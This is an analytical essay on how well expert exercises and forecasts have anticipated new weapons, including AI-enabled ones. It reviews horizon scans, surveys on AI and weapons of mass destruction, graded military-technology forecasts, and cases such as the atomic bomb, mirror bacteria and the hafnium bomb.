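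The specialists broadly agreed that AI is an "accelerator, not an equaliser". It can speed up many steps in developing a weapon, but an unskilled group would still be far behind a skilled one. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is obtaining nuclear material, which AI can't produce. For biological weapons, AI helps most with early research and much less with the practical problems of producing and using living organisms. For chemical weapons, the workshop participants expected AI to improve known classes of agent more than to create fundamentally new ones.

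The exercises were less consistent about who would gain most. The people Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought it would be states with plenty of expertise and money, while the workshop analysis gave the greatest advantage in biological and chemical weapons to mid-level actors, such as scientists who know the subject but have never worked on weapons. Both could be right, because a state might make the largest absolute advance while a mid-level group improves the most compared with what it could do before. Whom governments should watch therefore depends partly on which kind of gain concerns them more.

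The most immediate dangers the specialists identified were less exotic. AI could help plan an operation and produce disinformation. For example, false reports during a small biological attack could confuse the public-health response and increase casualties, even if the weapon was a known one that had not been modified.

Bajema and Zarka also give a reason to doubt that attackers will want new weapons. Many technical problems in this field were solved decades ago, and an attacker with a working method has little reason to risk an untested one. Several interviewees complained that analysts overestimate attackers' originality, when most terrorist groups and many states have kept to methods they know.

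This is a good argument about terrorists, but it is weaker for a large state, which employs scientists to find advantages its rivals don't have. It also relies on a history in which trying something new was slow and expensive, and AI could change that. Bajema and Zarka themselves allow that in five to ten years AI might move from making existing processes more efficient to enabling new capabilities, especially when combined with other technologies.

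Their other main argument is that AI models learn from examples, and the relevant data on weapons is often scarce or secret. There is even less data on a weapon that nobody has built. But a model might learn what it needs from civilian science, and Bajema and Zarka point out that biology and chemistry are becoming highly digital for commercial reasons. Models have improved greatly since the specialists answered the survey, so their judgements about what AI can design are probably more out of date than those about physical materials.

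### How worried are biosecurity experts?

Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, used the Delphi method to examine biological threats more closely. Synthetic biology is the design or redesign of biological parts and organisms for particular purposes. The researchers interviewed 13 biosecurity experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland in February 2024. Twelve of them then answered two rounds of surveys, and ten attended online workshops.

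The panel ranked five kinds of biological threat by concern. Naturally occurring outbreaks came first, with 54 points, followed by the accidental release of a natural pathogen, with 42. The deliberate release of a natural pathogen and the accidental release of a genetically modified one tied at 39. The deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen came last, with 31.

Yet 11 of the 12 experts expected that synthetic agents might become more relevant than conventional biological weapons within 50 years, and eight of them thought this possible within ten. This is compatible with their earlier answer, which compared an attack with accidents and natural outbreaks, which are much more common, rather than comparing two kinds of biological weapon. A government could reasonably spend most of its money on defences that work against any outbreak, while watching for changes in what attackers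 could make.

The panel named large language models and AI tools for designing proteins among the technologies most relevant to synthetic biology. None of the panel members specialised in AI, and Sabra and colleagues concede that such an expert might have helped. The experts gave their answers in 2024, about two years before publication, so their views on AI are the part of the study most likely to be out of date.

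The study's standards for agreement also matter because the panel was so small. Besides full consensus, the researchers reported a "weak tendential consensus" when at least 75% of the answers fell within three neighbouring points on a scale, and most of the scales had only five points. If 12 people answered a five-point question at random, at least nine would choose one of the middle three points more than a fifth of the time. Policymakers can therefore learn very little from the panel's weakest agreements, several of which were about how to raise awareness of biological risks.

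The panel's experts rated the scientific community's ability to detect advances that could lead to synthetic biological weapons as low to moderate. They gave the same rating to states' ability to identify and respond to such advances.

### Issues that participants proposed themselves

In the surveys on AI risks and weapons of mass destruction, experts answered the organisers' questions. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) also asked participants to propose the issues. The scan covered the military use of AI to enhance human performance, for example through devices that connect a soldier's brain to a computer.

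The researchers used the IDEA protocol much as the bioengineering scan did. They collected 62 different issues from 33 people in eight countries, 20 of whom met in Boston in June 2022 to discuss the highest-scoring issues. The final list has 12 issues, grouped by when each would matter most.

Within five years, the participants expected problems with AI that helps commanders make decisions, with training people to use it, and with how brain-controlled artificial limbs affect a person's sense of identity. Within ten years, they expected armed forces to use AI to select recruits, and soldiers to feel pressure to accept enhancements. Their more distant issues included hacking brain implants and directly linking several people's brains, which would make it hard to say who was responsible for an action.

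Most of these are ethical or legal questions. The researchers set out to identify ethical issues, and 26 of the 33 participants came from the humanities and social sciences. A panel of engineers and intelligence officers given the same open invitation might have produced a very different list.

Hacking brain implants is the issue most like a weapon. An enemy who could interfere with the judgement or senses of a whole army might win a battle in a way that no existing threat list describes. But armed forces would first have to fit large numbers of soldiers with connected implants, and they could avoid much of the danger by not doing so. The participants placed the issue more than ten years away.

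The scan also shows that the process can be slow. The workshop took place five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the article did not appear until December 2025, when more than two-thirds of the "less than five years" period had passed.

### Sorting the findings

The table sorts the main weapon-related findings by whether they concern an easier, a better or a new weapon. It leaves out issues such as consent and recruitment. The sorting requires some judgement, and several findings could go in more than one column.

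| Exercise | Known weapon made easier | Known weapon made better | New kind of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford workshop, 2017 | Automated hacking and phishing | Coordinated swarms of drones | None clear; attacks on AI systems come closest |
| London crime ranking, 2019 | Impersonation; vehicle attacks without a driver | Autonomous attack drones | None clear; disruption of AI-controlled systems comes closest |
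| Saeri and colleagues | Cheaper malware | Autonomous weapons; enhanced weapons of mass destruction | Cannot be separated from known weapons |
| Bajema and Zarka | Help with information and planning | Faster design; disinformation alongside an attack | None |
| Sabra and colleagues | Engineered pathogens within reach of more people | Pathogens and toxins with altered properties | None published |
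| Hereth and colleagues | None | Faster military decisions | None clear; hacking of brain implants comes closest |

No item clearly belongs in the third column. The two closest are attacks on AI systems that people depend on, which both early workshops discussed, and the hacking of brain implants. If a country's armed forces relied on a few AI systems, an enemy might defeat those forces without a battle by secretly corrupting the systems. However, both ideas can be described as familiar cyberattacks on new targets.

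The count depends partly on how "new" is defined. A pathogen designed with AI is in the second column because biological weapons are a known kind, even if nobody has seen that particular pathogen. A laboratory whose tests detect only known pathogens might reasonably call it new. Under that looser definition, the third column would contain several items, but all would be variations on a threat that governments already prepare for. The Ottawa workshop and RAND's crisis exercises would not add a clear case, because their organisers supplied most of the threats in advance.

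### Why is the third column empty?

Perhaps no new kind of weapon is near. The best support for this comes from the specialists in Bajema and Zarka's study, who examined weapons development stage by stage and found that the main physical obstacles remain. It also fits Alexander Kott's view that new technology itself seldom causes military surprise. But the specialists were answering questions about three known kinds of weapon, so their finding that AI has not transformed those weapons does not rule out a new kind.

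The methods are a more convincing explanation. Saeri and colleagues used an existing catalogue. Sabra and colleagues wrote the threats themselves and had their panel rank them. Bajema and Zarka organised their survey by type of weapon and stage of development, and chose near-term developments over speculative scenarios to help officials who have to set priorities now. Hereth and colleagues let participants propose anything within the ethics of enhancement. The Oxford group was open to any new threat but looked only five years ahead. These choices were reasonable because each group had another purpose, but as a result nobody in these exercises asked a broad group of weapons and AI specialists to name weapons that are not on any list.

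If a search was unlikely to find something, its failure to do so is weak evidence that the thing isn't there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official initially sees a 20% chance that a new kind of weapon is close enough for experts to identify. If the exercises had an 80% chance of finding such a weapon, an empty column should reduce the official's estimate to about 5%:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

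If they had only a 10% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall only slightly, from 20% to about 18%. The designs of these exercises suggest the actual chance of finding it was much closer to 10% than to 80%.

Experts may also have identified a new kind of weapon and kept it secret. Sabra and colleagues withheld the results of their scenario workshop because of information hazards, but their scenarios concerned biological agents, which are a known kind of weapon. Organisers can announce that they have found a new kind without describing it, and none of these groups has done so. Secrecy therefore probably explains little of why the published studies report no new kind of weapon. It could explain much more about exercises inside governments, which outsiders may not even know took place.

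## How often have forecasts of military technology been right?

One way to judge how likely experts are to name a weapon before it appears is to check old forecasts whose dates have passed. Researchers have graded well over a thousand technology forecasts, some of them military. Between 14% and 89% were right, depending on the study and the definition of success. Nearly all of these figures concern the threats and technologies that forecasters listed, and few researchers have counted what the forecasters left out.

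### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of listed threats that actually appear, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of actual threats that someone had listed, so missed threats lower it.

Suppose a panel lists 20 threats for the next fifteen years, and 12 of them appear. Its precision is 12/20, or 60%. But if 40 serious threats appear in total in that period, its recall is 12/40, or 30%. A minister who heard only the precision figure might think the panel had done fairly well, although it missed 28 threats.

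A panel can often improve one figure by letting the other get worse. If it had listed 100 threats and 30 of them had appeared, its precision would have fallen to 30% and its recall would have risen to 75%. The longer list would be better if the government only meant to watch each item for further signs, since a false alarm would then waste little effort, but worse if the government meant to build a defence against every item. Recall matters more in a search for a sudden and decisive weapon, because a government that misses the weapon could lose a war.

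Precision is much easier to measure than recall. A researcher can take an old list of forecasts and check each item. To measure recall, the researcher also has to list everything important that appeared and decide how finely to divide it. The internet could count as one development or as fifty. Most researchers have measured only precision, which they usually call "accuracy".

### Eighty-one forecasts about 2020

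*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the most encouraging study of military forecasts. Kott and Perconti both then worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which Perconti directed. They chose five sources from the 1990s that made specific predictions about military technology in 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an army project, and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They drew 81 forecasts from these sources, including one that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

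Ten senior army scientists assessed the forecasts independently, skipping any outside their own fields. Each forecast received four to ten scores, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it to use, even experimentally. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing answer and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

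The average score was 0.76. By a looser measure, 66 of the 81 forecasts (81%) were at least half true, and by the loosest, 72 (89%) pointed in a direction where researchers had made significant progress and were still working. The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, command systems and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

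In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, a later article for general readers, Kott (2019) concluded that armed forces could and should rely on disciplined forecasting when they plan major programmes. That may be fair for the programmes Kott had in mind, but the study is a weaker guide to novel weapon threats.

Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air technologies, and anything too sensitive to assess from public information. So the study has no data on the weapons that most of the exercises on AI have been about.

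They also removed the forecasters' hedges. If an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 provided that certain research succeeded, they changed this to say that it would be available. O'Hanlon had discussed uncertainty at length, but the scoring ignored this. A forecaster who gives each of ten technologies a 30% chance should expect about three of them to appear. If three did, this method would score the forecaster at 30%, even though the probabilities were accurate. Removing the hedges may well have lowered the overall score. It also means the study cannot show whether the forecasters knew which of their ideas were doubtful, which matters because most warnings about new weapons are doubtful.

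The most serious gap is that Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that appeared but that nobody had forecast. They acknowledge this, and call failing to forecast a technology "just as serious as an incorrect forecast". Their study measured the equivalent of the 60% in the invented example, and they left the equivalent of the 30% for later research.

The difficulty of the 81 forecasts is also hard to judge. One was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles through their guns in the 1980s. Some forecasts contradict each other. Two of the sources forecast that aircraft would carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons to be available on ground or air platforms. When forecasters take opposite sides, one of them is likely to be right whatever their skill. A fair test would compare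 the 76% with the score of a well-informed officer who, in 1995, had assumed that existing trends would continue. Such a comparison is rarely possible, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives this as one of the main reasons it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts.

Kott also argues for predictability from the history of weapons that fire directly at a visible target. Kott compared systems from the bowman of 1300 to the modern tank by the energy they could direct at a target in a given time, relative to their own weight. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Very different weapons lie close to the same curve, so Kott argues that disruptive inventions keep progress steady. But the curve only predicts roughly how powerful the next weapon of this type will be, not what it will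 look like. An officer in 1900 could have extended it correctly without thinking of the tank. The curve also doesn't cover other types of weapon, such as cyberattacks.

### Why other studies found lower figures

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), in which about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of those looking further. That study came from a project that the Tauri Group, a consultancy, carried out for the Pentagon and extended in 2012. According to the website New Space Economy, analysts on the larger, extended study took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Short-term forecasts again did better than long-term ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. But the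 analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be right. Because both studies came from the same project, they are not independent confirmation of each other.

The Tauri team used a much stricter rule about timing. It counted a forecast as a success only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a certain weapon would appear in 2020, 24 years later. Thirty percent of 24 years is about seven years, so the weapon would have to appear between 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true because the weapon was available by 2020, but the Tauri team would count it as a failure. If it appeared in 2026, the Tauri team would count the forecast as a success, but Kott and Perconti would not count it as true.

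The stricter rule makes sense for someone deciding when to buy a defence, because a weapon that arrives twelve years early is a serious problem. It is too harsh for someone compiling a list of threats, because it treats a weapon that arrived early the same as one that never arrived. Many of the Tauri failures may have been early arrivals. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were best at naming events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting dates.

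The timing rule can't explain the whole gap, however. The same company, under a new name, later graded 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found that 35% succeeded under the same rule, and the figure hardly changed between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty. The rule may hide a real decline, because it allows three years either way for a ten-year forecast but nine for a thirty-year one. The same rule produced 14% with another collection of forecasts, so the choice of forecasts must matter a great deal too.

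In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate these forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in each of the other eight fields, including defence. The worst forecasts included human hibernation and cheap, reasonably effective defences against ballistic missiles.

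Mullins verified 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 of them (37.5%) as successes. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the panel's figure was about 45%. The stricter rule therefore seems to have lowered the success rate by only a few points, although the two sets of forecasts were not identical. Muehlhauser also infers from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90–95% of the innovations to appear, which would mean they were overconfident.

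| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare, 20–30 years ahead | Available in any developed country by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Albright | 100 on technology, 33 years ahead | A good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 on six subjects, at least 10 years ahead | Happened within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
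| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, at least 11 years ahead | Happened within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |

The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference between the top and bottom rows. Kott and Perconti accepted early arrivals, gave partial credit, and required only that a technology be ready, even if no army had adopted it. The rest of the difference may come from easier forecasts. In 1976, George Wise also found a figure near the middle of the table after sorting old predictions into 18 areas of technology. The textbook section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that 45% of predictions were right in his median area, with a range from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials.

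In the study by Mullins, only 10 of 61 forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded. But nearly all of them came from one Delphi study, published by RAND in 1964, and many were so vague that the analysts had to guess what they meant. One was that by 1984 the armed forces would have a light, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers, a description that fits the bazooka, which dates from 1942. The result is better evidence of badly written forecasts than of poor expert judgement, and organisers can avoid the problem by defining in advance what would count as the threat appearing.

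### A horizon scan ten years later

All these forecasters said what they expected to happen, often with technologies that other people already knew about. The closest thing to a direct test of horizon scanning comes from conservation. In 2009 the Cambridge biologist William Sutherland and colleagues used private scoring and group discussion, much like the bioengineering panel, to pick 15 little-known issues that might seriously affect the world's wildlife and habitats. They revisited the list in *Ten Years On* (2019).

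Five of the 15 issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, went on to have wide effects. Six had moderate effects and one had low effects. The other three had not emerged. The scan's precision was therefore 80% (12/15) if any effect counts, and 33% (5/15) if only wide effects count.

This is better evidence of foresight than a correct forecast about guided tank munitions, because the organisers chose issues that few conservationists were following. Microplastics went from a specialist interest to a subject of legislation and news coverage. The three false alarms did little harm, since the organisers asked people only to pay attention.

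Fifteen issues are a small sample, though, and people who had helped to run the scans were judging their own work. The conservation scanners also had an advantage over weapons scanners, because nobody was hiding microplastics from them, whereas a state with a promising new weapon will try to keep it secret. Like the results for military technology, the figures cover only issues that were on the list. A full test would also count how many of the conservation problems of the 2010s were on it.

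### What the forecasters missed

*An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008) did cover omissions. It evaluated STAR21, a large study of the technologies that would matter to the US Army in the following decades, which the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, completed in 1992. Senior army scientists were asked to grade STAR21's forecasts on 104 topics as about right, too optimistic, too cautious or wrong, and they could also name developments that it had missed entirely.

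Very few forecasts were too cautious. The results fell about evenly into the other four categories, and the scientists gave the study an overall grade of about C. If the four groups had been exactly equal, about a third of STAR21's forecasts would have been right. Correct forecasts would also have made up about half of the correct forecasts and misses combined, which is a crude estimate of recall and probably too high, because the scientists named only the misses that occurred to them.

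It also treats every item as equally important. The successes included improvements to diesel engines. *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense* (Lyons, Chait and Valdes, 2009) lists among the misses the impact of the internet and the World Wide Web, international fibre-optic links, the proliferation of personal computing devices and the spread of wireless technology. STAR21 did foresee an "information explosion", but it overlooked the internet, which would carry most of that information and affect the army more than any development the study predicted.

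Albright found the best forecasts in this same field, information technology, as did Kott and Perconti. Computers had been getting faster and cheaper for decades, so anyone who forecast better sensors and quicker processing was likely to be right. But extending those trends would not have revealed the Web, which was a new use of existing machines and networks. Forecasts in a field can have high precision but poor recall, and this may also be true of AI. Experts can be right that models will get better at programming and biology but fail to anticipate what somebody will do with them.

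Some of the apparent misses in STAR21 were failures of communication. Lyons and colleagues found that the developments graders called missing were sometimes covered elsewhere in the study, such as in the separate volumes on weapon systems. The graders had mostly read extracts from a summary. Busy officials would probably have done the same, so warnings elsewhere in the study may not have helped them.

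European defence foresight after the attacks of September 2001 had gaps of a different kind. A later review of the public studies found that they had shifted from war between states to wider risks such as terrorism, pandemics, climate change and infrastructure failure. They barely mentioned the growth of authoritarian government or a more assertive Russia that combined military pressure with cyberattacks and other covert methods, and they said little or nothing about the global financial crisis. Many assumed that countries would keep becoming more dependent on one another.

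These studies correctly warned about pandemics well before 2020, and about attacks on the computer networks that run power, water and transport. Governments kept some foresight work secret, and that work may have been better. But the public studies relied almost entirely on a small community of security specialists, who all had the same recent events in mind.

The three big omissions matter for a search for new weapons, even though none of them was a technology. Analysts who think hostile states belong to the past will tend to dismiss a weapon that only a state could build, however well they understand the science.

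### Forecasts about AI since 2022

AI experts have a shorter record, but some of their forecasts can already be checked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

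The institute published its assessment in 2025. Across this question and three others about standard tests of AI models, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, even though they had the best general records. But the institute found no clear link between accuracy on such short-term questions and opinions about long-term catastrophe, so the specialists' greater accuracy on the test questions is not evidence that their higher estimates of catastrophic risk are correct.

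Specialists also underestimated AI progress in biology. In the winter of 2024–25 the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about AI's effect on the risk of an epidemic. Most did not expect a language model before 2030 that could match a top team of virologists on VCT, the test of practical laboratory knowledge. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, later found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level in April 2025.

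The specialists also estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model reached that level on VCT. A model has now reached it, but events can't yet show whether the 1.5% was right. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so it would take many decades of observation to tell them apart.

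Forecasts that cover a single year are somewhat easier to learn from. The investors behind the annual State of AI Report have graded 59 of its predictions since 2018 and count 53% as correct, or 66% with partial credit. They are grading their own predictions, and many concern business deals, but some of the misses are informative. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this as wrong after a year, but it later came true.

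The institute's experts also predicted the right event but got its date wrong, as Fye and colleagues found experts generally do. Because the organisers wrote the questions, the results don't measure recall, but they do give a reason to distrust the dates on existing threat lists. An exercise held in 2022 or 2024 may have set a threat aside because the necessary AI seemed ten years away. Its organisers could revisit such threats first, since that would take much less work than a new scan.

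## Were new kinds of weapon foreseen before they appeared?

Accuracy scores are based on a list of forecasts, so we can learn little from them about threats that nobody listed. Another approach is to start from the weapon and ask who first had the idea, how it reached other people, how long this was before anyone could build the weapon, and whether anybody acted.

Five cases allow a rough comparison: the atomic bomb, the misuse of proteins designed with AI, mirror bacteria, a hafnium bomb, and airliners used as missiles. Atomic bombs and airliners used as missiles have killed people. The hafnium bomb probably can't be built, and the two biological cases are still only warnings.

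### The atomic bomb

In June 1937 the US government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a study of how new inventions might change American life. The sociologist William Ogburn directed it for the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body. It was 450,000 words long, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. Later writers often call it a classic failure of foresight, saying that it missed nuclear energy, radar, jet engines and antibiotics.

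The study picked out 13 inventions that planners ought to examine immediately, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker. Nuclear energy was not one of them. The study is long and may well mention atomic energy elsewhere, but a passing remark would not have led planners to prepare for anything. The omission is understandable, because the study was mainly about social change, not weapons, and chemists in Berlin did not discover fission, the splitting of heavy atoms on which the bomb depends, until December 1938.

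In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in London, realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on an enormous scale, though he didn't know which element would sustain one. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy cities. Szilard applied for patents in 1934 and later assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Ogburn's contributors therefore couldn't have read that patent, though Wells's novel was available to them.

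After the discovery of fission, Szilard helped to draft the letter that Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt in August 1939. It warned of extremely powerful bombs but said they might be too heavy to carry by aircraft. Roosevelt set up a small advisory committee, which had little money and moved slowly.

A memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in March 1940 had more effect. The two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham had time to think about fission because their foreign origins kept them out of the university's secret work on radar. They calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed, so an aircraft could carry it. They also expected no shelter to give reliable protection, thought Germany might already be working on the weapon, and argued that the best defence would be to have one too. The memorandum therefore covered the capability, the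 vulnerability, the actor and the mitigation, which are the four parts of an emerging threat.

A colleague passed the memorandum to the government's scientific advisers, who within weeks set up a group later called the MAUD Committee to examine it. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the United States to build one. The large American programme, the Manhattan Project, began in 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945, five years after the memorandum and almost twelve after Szilard's idea. The committee was an important convened panel, but Frisch and Peierls had given it a specific claim to check.

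### Two lists of bioengineering issues

The 2017 and 2020 bioengineering scans are a more direct test of horizon scanning because their organisers asked for emerging issues and published the results.

In the first scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), 27 participants from Britain and the United States narrowed 70 issues to 20. The list included gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population), military funding of biological engineering, illegal drugs made by engineered microbes, and tampering with digital DNA data. The participants also warned that safety rules based on lists of named organisms would work badly for engineered organisms that fit no existing category. Tests of AI models that cover only named dangers have much the same weakness.

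The 2020 list had more on deliberate misuse. Kemp and colleagues included the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain, the misuse of DNA databases by governments, and remote-controlled "cloud labs" whose operators may not ask why a customer wants an experiment done. They also included "function-based" protein design, in which a scientist decides what a protein should do and then designs one that does it. They expected machine learning to make this much easier, and warned that someone might use it to produce agents more lethal or more selective than existing ones, including some that work in new ways. They placed this issue among those most relevant within five years.

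The scan was right about the technology. Six months after it was published, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers who used computers to predict protein shapes and design new proteins. The scan also warned of misuse, but nobody is publicly known to have used a designed protein as a weapon. In March 2024 more than 90 protein designers signed voluntary safety commitments, but there is no clear evidence that the scan influenced them.

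This warning was useful but not very surprising. Protein prediction was already improving quickly, so the participants had to extend a trend and consider who might abuse it. Most of the weapons they had in mind would also be improved versions of known ones. Their timing was sometimes less accurate. The 2017 participants expected platform technologies, which let scientists adapt one vaccine design to many diseases, to matter most after more than ten years. Kemp and colleagues point out that by May 2020, many of the COVID-19 vaccine candidates came from such platforms.

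Neither final list included mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, and some scientists fear that natural defences would not work against them. Wintle and colleagues left out some issues, such as xenobiology, as too improbable, too difficult or too distant. Xenobiology is the attempt to create life with an unfamiliar chemistry. Biologists often include mirror life in it, but Wintle and colleagues don't say whether anyone proposed mirror life. They concede that the kinds of issues they left out "can make good horizon issues precisely for the reasons we excluded them", and suggest a separate exercise for them.

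The 2017 participants also came close to foreseeing the worry about mirror bacteria. One of their 20 issues was bacteria with an altered genetic code, which they thought might lead to "invulnerable microbes" that grow unchecked in nature. The two worries are very similar, so the participants could evidently reason about this sort of danger, but they applied that reasoning to a technology that was already being developed.

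The result also depended heavily on who took part. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, although Wintle and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial. Another group of 27 might have chosen many different issues. The later warning about mirror bacteria shared no authors with either scan.

For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 26 people chose 15 issues from 96. One was the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules, which are the building blocks of mirror organisms rather than whole organisms. The scan appeared a year after the public warning, so the panel did not discover the issue. The scan may still have been useful, because the panel looks for issues that conservationists don't yet know about, even if chemists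 do.

### How the mirror-bacteria warning arose

In 1992, soon after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, *Science* printed a letter warning that mirror life would resist attack by normal life and that its makers should consider this carefully before they started. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a set of slides for a National Academies workshop, quotes the letter and a 2010 *Wired* article with a similar warning. Researchers in the field did not take the idea seriously at the time because nobody was close to making such an organism.

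In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia for four days to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. They recommended funding early work towards mirror bacteria, partly because it might lead to new medicines (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls that the group included no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist. Nobody there was therefore well placed to work out whether an experiment might do harm, though the ethicists could raise the question.

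By then, staff at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks for about three years. Someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy began to fund Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt had pioneered a way of making gene drives and then argued publicly for caution in using them.

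Esvelt grew more worried as he read, but the question involved several fields outside his expertise. In February 2022 he explained his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the leading immunologists, ecologists and microbiologists he consulted. The argument contained something new to each of them. Relman later said that it took two years to come to grips with the possibility, according to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*.

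From late 2023 a growing group of scientists tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared a grant to develop mirror-life technologies. In the second half of 2024 they wrote up their conclusions and briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments. Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism* that Glass also briefed a security committee of synthetic biologists under embargo a few weeks before publication.

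*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. It appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Most of the 38 authors had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Adamala told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that they now feared the field because of the same practical uses that had attracted them to it. They had known many of the relevant facts for years, but had thought of them as advantages.

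The group estimated that building mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. James Smith, who helped to coordinate the group, told 80,000 Hours that the usual estimate was 10 to 30 years, but he doubted that it fully allowed for AI speeding up the work. Smith also said that well-meaning scientists were now unlikely to build them, so he worried most about people who might want to cause enormous harm. Very few people would have a reason to use mirror bacteria, since they could spread to the attacker's own country.

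Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist, told Ornes that among dangers to humanity they were "about position 382 on my list". The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a summary of a September 2025 workshop, records one participant's view that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is missing. That evidence may remain unavailable, because the most decisive test would be to build the organism.

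Others have acted on the warning about mirror organisms anyway. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium in July 2025, and research funders including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have said they will not pay for work leading to a mirror organism. If the warning was a false alarm, this caution will have prevented some research needlessly. Adamala and colleagues tried to limit that loss by not calling for restrictions on research into mirror-image medicines.

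### The hafnium bomb

A specialist's idea can also be wrong. Some atomic nuclei can hold extra energy for years before releasing it. In the late 1990s a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays could make one form of the metal hafnium release this energy early. If the effect was real and someone could trigger it very fast in many atoms, a small bomb might be far more powerful than any ordinary explosive of the same weight. In 2003 *New Scientist* reported that such weapons could set off an arms race.

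JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the US government on defence, found the claim implausible, and reviewers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, were also sceptical. Physicists from several national laboratories then looked for the effect with a much more intense X-ray source and didn't find it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, still supported work on hafnium, but the programme lost its funding in the mid-2000s.

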